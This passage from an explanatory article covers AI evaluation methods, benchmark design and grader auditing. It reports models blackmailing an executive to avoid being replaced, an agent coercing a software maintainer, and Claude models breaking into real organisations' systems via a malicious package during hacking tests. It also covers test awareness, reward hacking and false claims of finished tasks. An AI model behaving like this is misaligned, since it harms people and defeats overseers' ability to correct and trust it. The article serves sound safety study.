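A perfect copy of real use is hardest to build for agents, whose work depends on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6%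 of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses.

The method has other limits. The main study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and the coding product Codex. Usage may also change once a more capable model is released. For some categories, the grader looks for signs of intent in the model's written reasoning, so the results depend on that reasoning being honest. As the rule of three implies, the method also misses rare events, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues still recommend deliberately difficult tests for rare, severe failures.

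### Public conversations instead of private logs

Only the company that runs a product can replay its private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with rates from ChatGPT.

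The old WildChat conversations worked better than their age would suggest. For the three models that Williams and colleagues also analysed, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. Individual forecasts could still be far off, with 95% of them falling within about a factor of 11. Within a given category, the predicted ranking of the five models had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use. An outside auditor could therefore learn roughly which problems are common, but could easily be wrong about which of two similar models is safer.

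WildChat was much less useful for six categories related to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Raw errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all the misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's work.

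Sheahan and Carroll also used ordinary chats from WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They then compared their ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The 11 models in both rankings came out in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.973.

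Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the two tests may agree because common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, largely determine Petri's overall score as well as the results from everyday conversations. If so, the agreement shows little about rare, dangerous behaviour in either test, and is weak evidence that everyday conversations can reveal how a model would behave in an emergency. They also acknowledge that the judge, GPT-5.4, may favour models from its own company. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share that preference.

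### Evaluation awareness

A constructed test can produce misleading results even about the situation it imitates if the model notices that the situation is artificial. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this awareness can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

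Constructed scenarios tend to contain clues that they are tests. Some clues are in the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Others are in the plot. A scenario designed to force one particular choice has to rule out the alternatives, and the messages from its human characters are often written by a language model and may read that way.

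Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise different tests. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test or real use. Other AI monitors searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about its oversight or grading. The table compares real conversations, replayed ones and four kinds of traditional test. "Scheming" here means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend, and "reward hacking" means satisfying a grader without doing the task properly.

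| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The replayed conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones, but this was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. A new model would continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference.

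The first column overstates the problem with the traditional tests because it shows whether a model can identify a test when asked, not whether it thinks about being tested while working. Almost every AIME question was recognisable, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight or grading in only 1.5% of them. Recognition is also harmless if it doesn't change the answer, and a model that knows it is sitting a mathematics exam still has to solve the problem. The 26.8% for scheming tests is unrepresentative because one test of sabotage supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and nearly all of the mentions. Eight of the 15 scheming tests had no mentions.

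Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it studied, internal activity differed between test prompts and prompts from real use, but a model could carry that information without using it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Testers could correct for awareness if it always shifted results by the same amount, but so far they can't even be sure in which direction it shifts them.

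### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

The best-known constructed safety test is a set of experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. The experiments gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm. In the main version, the assistant had instructions to serve American interests. It then read emails showing that the firm was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace the assistant that day with a model that had the new goals. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair.

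In a scenario built by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. No prompt told the models to blackmail anyone, but Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario to make harmful behaviour by two of its own models more likely, and had closed off the alternatives. For example, emails in the scenario implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach.

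Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* by comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim to sign, reviewed recordings of the sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues argue that, in the same way, a researcher who writes a story in which blackmail is the obvious next step learns little about a model's own tendencies when the model takes that step.

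They also argue that an alarming story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. In many experiments, a model receives two conflicting goals and sometimes follows the one that the researchers consider wrong. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver after reading that another is better. That experiment would have the same structure, but nobody would see the model's behaviour as a threat to humanity.

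Some of Summerfield and colleagues' general criticisms don't fit the blackmail experiments well. They object to anecdotes and missing control conditions, but Anthropic ran each model 100 times and included a version with no threat and no conflict of goals, in which no model blackmailed anyone. The models also weren't simply following instructions, since Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96%, when Anthropic told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

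Their objection to treating the rates as general tendencies is much stronger, and Anthropic's own variations on the scenario support it. When Anthropic kept the threat of replacement but removed the goal conflict, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero. In a related scenario about leaking secret documents, Claude Opus 4's rate ranged from 2% to 84% depending on which of eight goals it had. Rates that vary this much with the details of the scenario can't be estimates of how often a model would blackmail or leak documents at work.

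### Possibility and frequency

Anthropic describes the experiments as stress tests rather than such estimates. It considers the exact scenarios unlikely to occur, and said in 2025 that it knew of no real cases. The follow-up *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes its findings as early warning signs. It advises caution about the rates because the team was looking for failures and had tailored the scenarios to some of the models. On this view, one well-documented failure is enough to show that safety training can fail, which a company should know when deciding whether an assistant may send emails without approval.

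Summerfield and colleagues accept that individual examples can draw attention to possible dangers, but argue that nobody can tell a lasting tendency from a response to one peculiar situation without knowing how reliably the behaviour recurs and under what conditions. They also distinguish a model that can do harm from one inclined to do it, since people can give an obedient model better instructions. The 37% result weakens that reassurance, at least for Claude Opus 4 in this scenario.

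Even a test meant only to show that a behavior is possible needs to resemble real life to some extent. If the model treats the emails as fiction and plays along, the experiment shows only that it can write a blackmailer's part. Anthropic tried to check this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It concluded that the situation was a test in 64.8% of 500 runs and real in 21.4%. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55.1% of those it called real.

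This is the opposite of what the fiction explanation predicts, and it suggests that artificial scenarios could understate the danger. But the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, so the two groups may differ in other ways. A line of reasoning that leads towards blackmail may also lead the model to describe the situation as real. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

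At least one similar case has now occurred in real use. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that proposed a code change to the plotting library matplotlib. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into reversing the decision. This supports the claim that agents can try to coerce people outside a laboratory, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often they will.

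Newer Claude models do much better on the original blackmail tests, according to Lynch and colleagues. But the scenario has been public since 2025, so good behaviour in it is weaker evidence of how the models would behave in unfamiliar situations.

### Simulations connected to the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

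Anthropic first said that these were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the real targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment withdraws much of that defence. It finds that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The original model had clearly recognised about 1% as real. That comparison is somewhat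 unfair, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original did not. Still, the original described 72% of the results as part of the simulation.

Anthropic also edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from points within it. In reruns from just before the model committed to publishing the package, it said the target might be real in about 11% of runs without signs of a real system and 88% with them. It continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

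Among the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in reruns from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

These incidents suggest that reckless behaviour in a constructed test is worth investigating even if the model has correctly identified the test. A model that considers harm acceptable in a simulation becomes dangerous when it is wrong about being in one, or too ready to believe that it is. A critic can still reasonably give harmful behaviour in a test less weight if the model believed that nobody could get hurt.

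Anthropic compared its models in a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against reading these as real-world rates, because the AI auditor running the exercise actively tried to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often agents meet impossible tasks with unclear permissions. In every harmful run, the model also correctly stated that at least some part of the situation was fake. By contrast, Claude Opus 4 had behaved better in the blackmail scenario when it called the situation a test.

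The models in the incidents ran without the safety filters that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is usual in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that its current filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so customers are unlikely to see this behaviour often. Replaying customers' conversations would probably not have revealed the behaviour before release, because few resemble an unfiltered hacking exercise that runs for ten hours or more. Anthropic's constructed tests missed it too. None combined conflicting signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and the company added such a test only after the incidents.

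## Building tests that are both realistic and reliably graded

Logs contain suitable requests for most everyday work, though not for Anthropic's hacking exercises. The difficulty is turning these requests into tasks that a grader can mark reliably.

Four recent benchmarks combine realistic tasks with reliable grading in different ways. CursorBench takes its tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 109 coding sessions in which the user sent several messages. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 260 new tasks, written to match the mix of requests in Tencent's usage data without copying any request. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) pairs 100 short everyday requests, such as choosing a restaurant, with cluttered collections of personal files.

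### Choosing and sampling the target use

The designer first has to decide whose requests the score should represent. For ShellBench, Koc and colleagues chose everyday requests to personal assistants, starting with 10.5 million from users who had agreed to share their data. Software grouped requests with similar meanings, and the team kept the 250 largest groups. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each, classified 233 groups as coherent and wrote a short scenario for each of those, which developers used to build tasks. Every task counts equally, whatever the size of its group, so a ShellBench score is not the success rate on an average request.

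Cursor finds tasks with Cursor Blame, a tool that traces code in a project's history back to the request that produced it. Jain explains that this provides both a real request and a working solution. But it can only find requests that an agent handled well enough for a developer to keep the code. Wu and colleagues introduced a similar bias by removing sessions in which the user had written most of the final change. Both methods exclude some of the work that agents failed at, where a better agent would help most.

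Filters can remove a great deal without visibly changing the mix of tasks. SWE-Together kept about 1% of 11,260 sessions. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, reduced 76,155 sessions with an agent called OpenClaw to 281 tasks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets was below 0.05 on all four measures compared: type of task, number of user messages, tools available and number of tool calls. But the team had rejected tasks that required subjective judgement and many that depended on private services, and none of the four measures would show this. The alignment score developed with JetBrains data wouldn't show such losses either, so a designer should also publish a list of what the filters removed.

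### Oversampling rare requests

If a designer tests extra examples of rare requests, the score has to give each type its proper weight. In the invented customer-support example, let n(x) be the number of test tasks of type x and û(x) the success rate observed on them. With a perfect grader, the reweighted score and its standard error (the typical size of the error that comes from the chance selection of tasks) are:

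V̂ = Σ p(x) û(x)

SE(V̂) = √( Σ p(x)² u(x)[1 − u(x)] / n(x) )

If the company can run only 300 tasks, it could divide them in proportion to use, or test 100 of each type and reweight the results by p.

| Allocation of 300 tasks | Order status | Refunds | Legal complaints | Standard error, overall | Standard error, complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 210 | 75 | 15 | 1.7 points | 12.6 points |
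| Equal numbers, reweighted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |

For complaints alone, the standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 15) = 0.126 with 15 tasks and √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.049 with 100. Using equal numbers of each request type therefore makes the estimate for complaints much more precise. It makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise, because the order-status requests, which lose the most test tasks, have a 95% success rate and so their results vary little.

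The extra complaints help the company compare assistants. The rival assistant handles 70% of complaints, 30 points more than the original. With 15 separately drawn complaints for each assistant, the standard error of that difference would be 17 points, so the company could easily miss the improvement. With 100 each, the standard error would be 7 points.

A reweighted score is accurate only if the weights match real use. If complaints made up 10% of requests instead of 5%, with order status down to 65%, the original assistant's usefulness would be 85.8%, not 88.5%. That error is larger than the standard error of either design. Publishing the success rate for each request type reduces the problem, because readers can then weight the types themselves, for example by the money at stake.

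Lv and colleagues use this method. They sampled common categories in proportion to use, gave rare ones a minimum number of tasks, and defined a score that weights each category by its share of the logs. Their leaderboard ranks models by the plain average, which probably makes little difference because the final mix of task types is still close to that of the logs. Neither score can correct for the filters, since giving a category more weight doesn't replace the examples that were removed if only those a program can check are left.

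### Rebuilding the working environment

An agent can't carry out a request such as "fix the failing test" without the project it refers to. For each session, Wu and colleagues restored the repository to a recorded version inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment that starts in the same state for every agent. They rejected sessions whose main result depended on live services, private passwords or managing pull requests. Lv and colleagues replaced some private services with simple stand-ins and rejected tasks where this was impossible.

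ShellBench's personal files are invented, which avoids publishing anyone's emails and receipts. A developer received a scenario and created the files that the user in it might have, along with simulated applications. An automatic check and two reviewers then judged whether the result was realistic. The 90 tasks that an AI judge grades have a median of 188 files, most of them irrelevant, whereas GDPval supplies only the files that the work needs. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for dinner. A saved web page lists a bistro as open, but according to an email it has a private booking that evening. Another restaurant has two branches, and the available table is at the more distant one.

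*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that most of the benchmark's tasks contain a complication, such as outdated records or similar-looking accounts. Real folders contain such complications too, but nobody knows how often they affect an ordinary request. So even if each file is realistic, the tasks may be harder than the work they represent.

The environment also includes the harness that connects the model to the files. Koc and colleagues ran 18 models in each of their five harnesses. Within one harness, the best and worst models' scores differed by a median of 47.9 percentage points, while switching harnesses changed a model's score by a median of 8.3 points. Among the five best models, the harness affected scores slightly more than the model did (9.6 points against 7.9). The team picked those five by their observed scores, which makes the comparison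 between them less reliable. Even so, a buyer choosing among leading models should test them in the harness the staff will use.

### Writing or keeping the request

CursorBench keeps its task descriptions short. One is just an error report with the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an interview with Nate Schmidt, who runs evaluations at Cursor. In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model challenges the mistake.

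Cai and colleagues worked out how often Tencent's users make different kinds of request, then wrote new requests in similar proportions rather than using any real messages. Each request is in the voice of a colleague or customer. In one task, a product manager wants to know whether a new checkout page increased sales, and adds that purchases made long afterwards shouldn't count. The agent has to work out the time limit from the project.

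Because the tasks contain no user data, Tencent can publish them all, including the tests and reference solutions. Anyone can therefore check whether a task is fair, which is impossible with CursorBench. But Tencent doesn't publish the usage data, so outsiders can't check whether the mix of tasks matches real use. Tencent also had to imagine how a busy colleague would phrase each request. Of the 80 coding tasks, 34 come from real changes to public projects, and the other 46 use rewritten or fully synthetic code.

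Rewriting real messages can also make a test over-specified. Lv and colleagues turned each user's message into an instruction that makes sense without the earlier conversation. Of the resulting instructions, 91.8% include a constraint, such as a file path, a format or a quantity, compared with 42.3% in SWE-bench. The team treats this as a sign of realism, but it could equally be a sign of over-specification, given how little detail the coding requests in RealSWE contained. Counting constraints in the users' original messages in the same way would show which it is.

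### Simulated users

When a test continues over several messages, something has to play the user. Replaying the recorded messages word for word would often make no sense, because a new agent makes different mistakes from the original one. Wu and colleagues therefore have a language model play the user. They give it an analysis of the recorded session, which covers what the user wanted and what prompted each message. After every turn, it also gets a summary of what the agent just did. It can then stay silent or send one message, for example to correct the agent or add a requirement.

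This makes it possible to measure how much help an agent needs:

User Correction = (explicit corrections) + 0.2 × (milder hints)

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of tasks per attempt with an average User Correction of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with an average of 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between success and correction was −0.92. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less steering. But part of this correlation is built in, because the simulator sends corrections when the work is wrong or incomplete. The measure is more useful for comparing agents with equal success rates, where it could show that one takes up more of the user's time. Here, the two models that tied at 58%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also tied on corrections.

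The simulator also changes the task by leaving out some requirements. By Wu and colleagues' weighted measure, it conveyed between 71% and 74% of what the original users had asked for. The grading criteria come from the original session, so an agent may lose marks for missing a requirement that the simulator never mentioned. The share conveyed was similar for every model, which suggests that the omissions distort the scores more than the ranking.

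When four annotators compared pairs of transcripts, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, they mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But messages that look human can still come at times when a real person wouldn't send them. The simulator can't interrupt an agent that has gone wrong, edit a file itself or see the screen. The 109 tasks also have fairly clear goals, so they provide little evidence about users who are still deciding what they want.

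WorkBuddy Bench has no simulated user. Cai and colleagues deliberately left details out of the requests but disabled the tool that lets agents ask about them. This makes the test cheaper and easier to repeat, but an agent can earn credit for a lucky guess and gets none for recognising that it should ask.

### Rubrics and agentic graders

Designers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for an acceptable result, instead of relying on fixed tests. An *agentic grader*, an AI agent that can open files and run programs, then checks the work against the rubric. CursorBench, SWE-Together and most of ShellBench use agentic graders, which can accept a function with an unexpected name if it does what the user wanted.

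Wu and colleagues fix the rubric for each task before they grade any agent's work, so the grader can't adjust its standard to fit a particular solution. Each goal has a weight, and an attempt succeeds if the weights of the goals it meets add up to at least 0.85 out of 1. A rubric fixed in advance can still be wrong. The team recovered the code changes from the original sessions for 93 tasks, and those changes reached 0.85 on only 73. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as explaining the cause of a bug to the user, which code changes can't show. Some recovered changes were incomplete, and a few of the original solutions were faulty.

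ShellBench counts an attempt as successful only if it meets every criterion. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because the answer did not name the files behind the decision. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

Koc sees such failures as evidence that agents find the right information but fail to carry it through to the answer. The request did ask for the file names, so the grader was strict but not over-specified. The request itself may be over-specified, though, because requests in 77 tasks ask which files the agent used, and it seems unlikely that so many people would want file names in a note about something like dinner. The original requests are private, so outsiders can't check whether people asked for them.

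Other strict criteria are easier to defend. In one planning task, 646 of 846 attempts failed to account for a child's school pickup, which a parent would need the plan to include whether or not the request mentioned it. Across the benchmark, 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion failed a safety criterion, for example by exposing private information, and a score based only on correctness would have counted them as successes.

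Koc and colleagues checked their AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, against human annotators on 278 individual criteria, and the two agreed on 89.9%. The annotators overturned 12 of the judge's 198 passes (6%) and 16 of its 80 fails (20%). These errors matter more when one criterion can decide the result. Each task has about eight criteria, so if 6% of passing verdicts were wrong, independently of one another, about 39% of attempts marked successful would contain at least one wrong verdict. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in doubtful work, but the team did not have people grade whole attempts.

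GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote the scenarios, helped screen the tasks and was one of the models tested. It came third with 61.4%, behind GPT-6 Astra (62.5%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%). With gaps this small, a slight bias toward its own style when grading could change the order. Grading the same attempts with a model from another company would show whether it does. A clearer weakness in all three models is inconsistency across repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts in only 48.8% of cases, although some of the variation may come from the judge.

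### Auditing the grader

A designer can measure a grader's mistakes by giving it work whose quality is already known. For a sample of tasks, several people each write a solution from the request alone, without seeing the reference solution or the tests. Others write inadequate solutions that might fool the grader, such as code that handles only the easy case or a report that describes work nobody did. Before anyone runs the grader, separate reviewers judge whether each solution meets the user's needs. The share of correct solutions that the grader rejects estimates r, and the share of inadequate ones that it accepts estimates a.

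The correct solutions have to be independent because people who make the same assumptions will miss the same faults. If a test rejects 30% of correct solutions, one independent solution has a 30% chance of exposing the fault, and five have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). The reference solution adds almost nothing, since the tests usually come from it. Even five accepted solutions are weak evidence about a single task, because a grader that rejected 45% of correct work would still accept all five about one time in twenty. Designers can get more precise estimates by pooling solutions from many tasks.

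With estimates of both error rates, the designer can solve the earlier formula for the true success rate:

u = (s − a) / (1 − r − a)

On legal complaints, the hypothetical grader gives a pass rate of 0.70. It accepts every good reply and half of the bad ones, so the true share of good replies is u = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The correction works only if the bad solutions in the audit resemble those that the models produce. Training a model on the grader may lead to new kinds of bad solutions that the grader accepts, so each audit should include recent failures from the models under test. Repairing the grader is better than correcting its scores, because the correction also magnifies chance errors, doubling them in this example.

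Cai and colleagues apply a minimal version of this audit to their coding tasks. A task enters the benchmark only if the unchanged project scores at most 0.3 and the reference solution scores 1. Like the original SWE-bench procedure, this doesn't exclude tests that only the reference can pass. Some seem to remain, since Cai and colleagues report that models sometimes produced the right behaviour but failed because they had used the wrong function name or output format. For the office tasks, they also reran the grader on saved submissions to check that it did not penalise valid, high-quality work, which is closer to a full audit.

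### Comparing scores with results in use

Even a well-audited test may not predict how useful a model will be. Cursor compares CursorBench with measurements from its live product. Jain describes controlled experiments in which the company changes one feature and tracks several signs of how well the agent served developers. In one, it removed a tool that searches code by meaning and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large projects. Such experiments can also reveal work that scores well but frustrates developers.

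Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking of models matches these live measurements more closely than public benchmarks do. This is the right kind of evidence, and most benchmarks lack it. But Cursor chose the live measurements, and outsiders have access to neither the measurements nor the tasks. A match is also weaker evidence when few models are compared. With five models, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the live one exactly or with only one neighbouring pair swapped. The comparison is most informative for models of similar ability.

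A company could make the evidence more convincing by recording its expected ranking of the models before a release, as OpenAI recorded predictions for Deployment Simulation. It would then randomly assign users to models and compare the models on measures chosen in advance. Some of these measures, such as whether the code is still in the project a month later, should not depend on users' approval.

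Gemini 4 Neon leads CursorBench 4.1 with 65.4% at an average cost of $10.67 per task, according to Cursor. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 61.3% at its highest setting, at an average cost of $48.11. Cursor warns on the leaderboard that small differences may not be meaningful but gives no margins of error. The leaderboard includes no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, and because the test is closed, nobody outside the company can run it on newer ones.

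Cai and colleagues object that outsiders also can't rule out a bias towards Cursor's own agent. The choice of engineers is another limitation. Agreement with live results from Cursor's customers would be some evidence that the engineers' tasks represent other developers' work, but it would not show that the ranking holds for people who use a different product.

### Refreshing the tasks

Cursor updates its test every few months to keep up with changes in how developers use agents. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and fixing code. Later versions added planning, code review and the use of advanced tools, and version 4.0 added longer projects.

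Updating a benchmark makes scores hard to compare over time. Anthropic reported 72.9% for Claude Fable 5, evidently on an earlier version, while its successor scored 61.3% on version 4.1. Because the tasks changed, the newer model may not be worse. Running several models on both versions would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

Lv and colleagues keep each release fixed and publish later ones separately, recording the period covered and how much the mix of requests has changed. When they repeated their procedure on newer logs, 11,638 sessions produced only 34 tasks. A score of 50% on 34 tasks has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A small refresh can therefore reveal new kinds of requests but may be too small to show whether models have improved.

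### Matching the test to its purpose

The right balance between realism and strict grading depends on how the score will be used. Training demands the most from the grader, and release decisions usually need two separate sets of tasks.

| Purpose | How closely requests should follow use | How strict grading should be |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Very closely, with the buyer's own requests, files, tools and weights | As strict as the buyer would be, with any adequate solution accepted |
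| Tracking progress | Loosely, with tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement and some kept the same between versions | Equally strict every year, with an audit whenever scores approach the maximum |
| Finding a weakness | Only as far as needed to trigger the behaviour, with everything else held constant | Strict about the behaviour under study and lenient about the rest |
| Training | Broadly, with short and incomplete requests included but no need for exact proportions | Very strict about inadequate work, without unstated details, and with a different grader for the final test |
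| Deciding on release | Very closely for estimating common failures, and loosely for a separate search for rare, severe ones | Strict enough to miss few severe failures, with people reviewing the doubtful cases |
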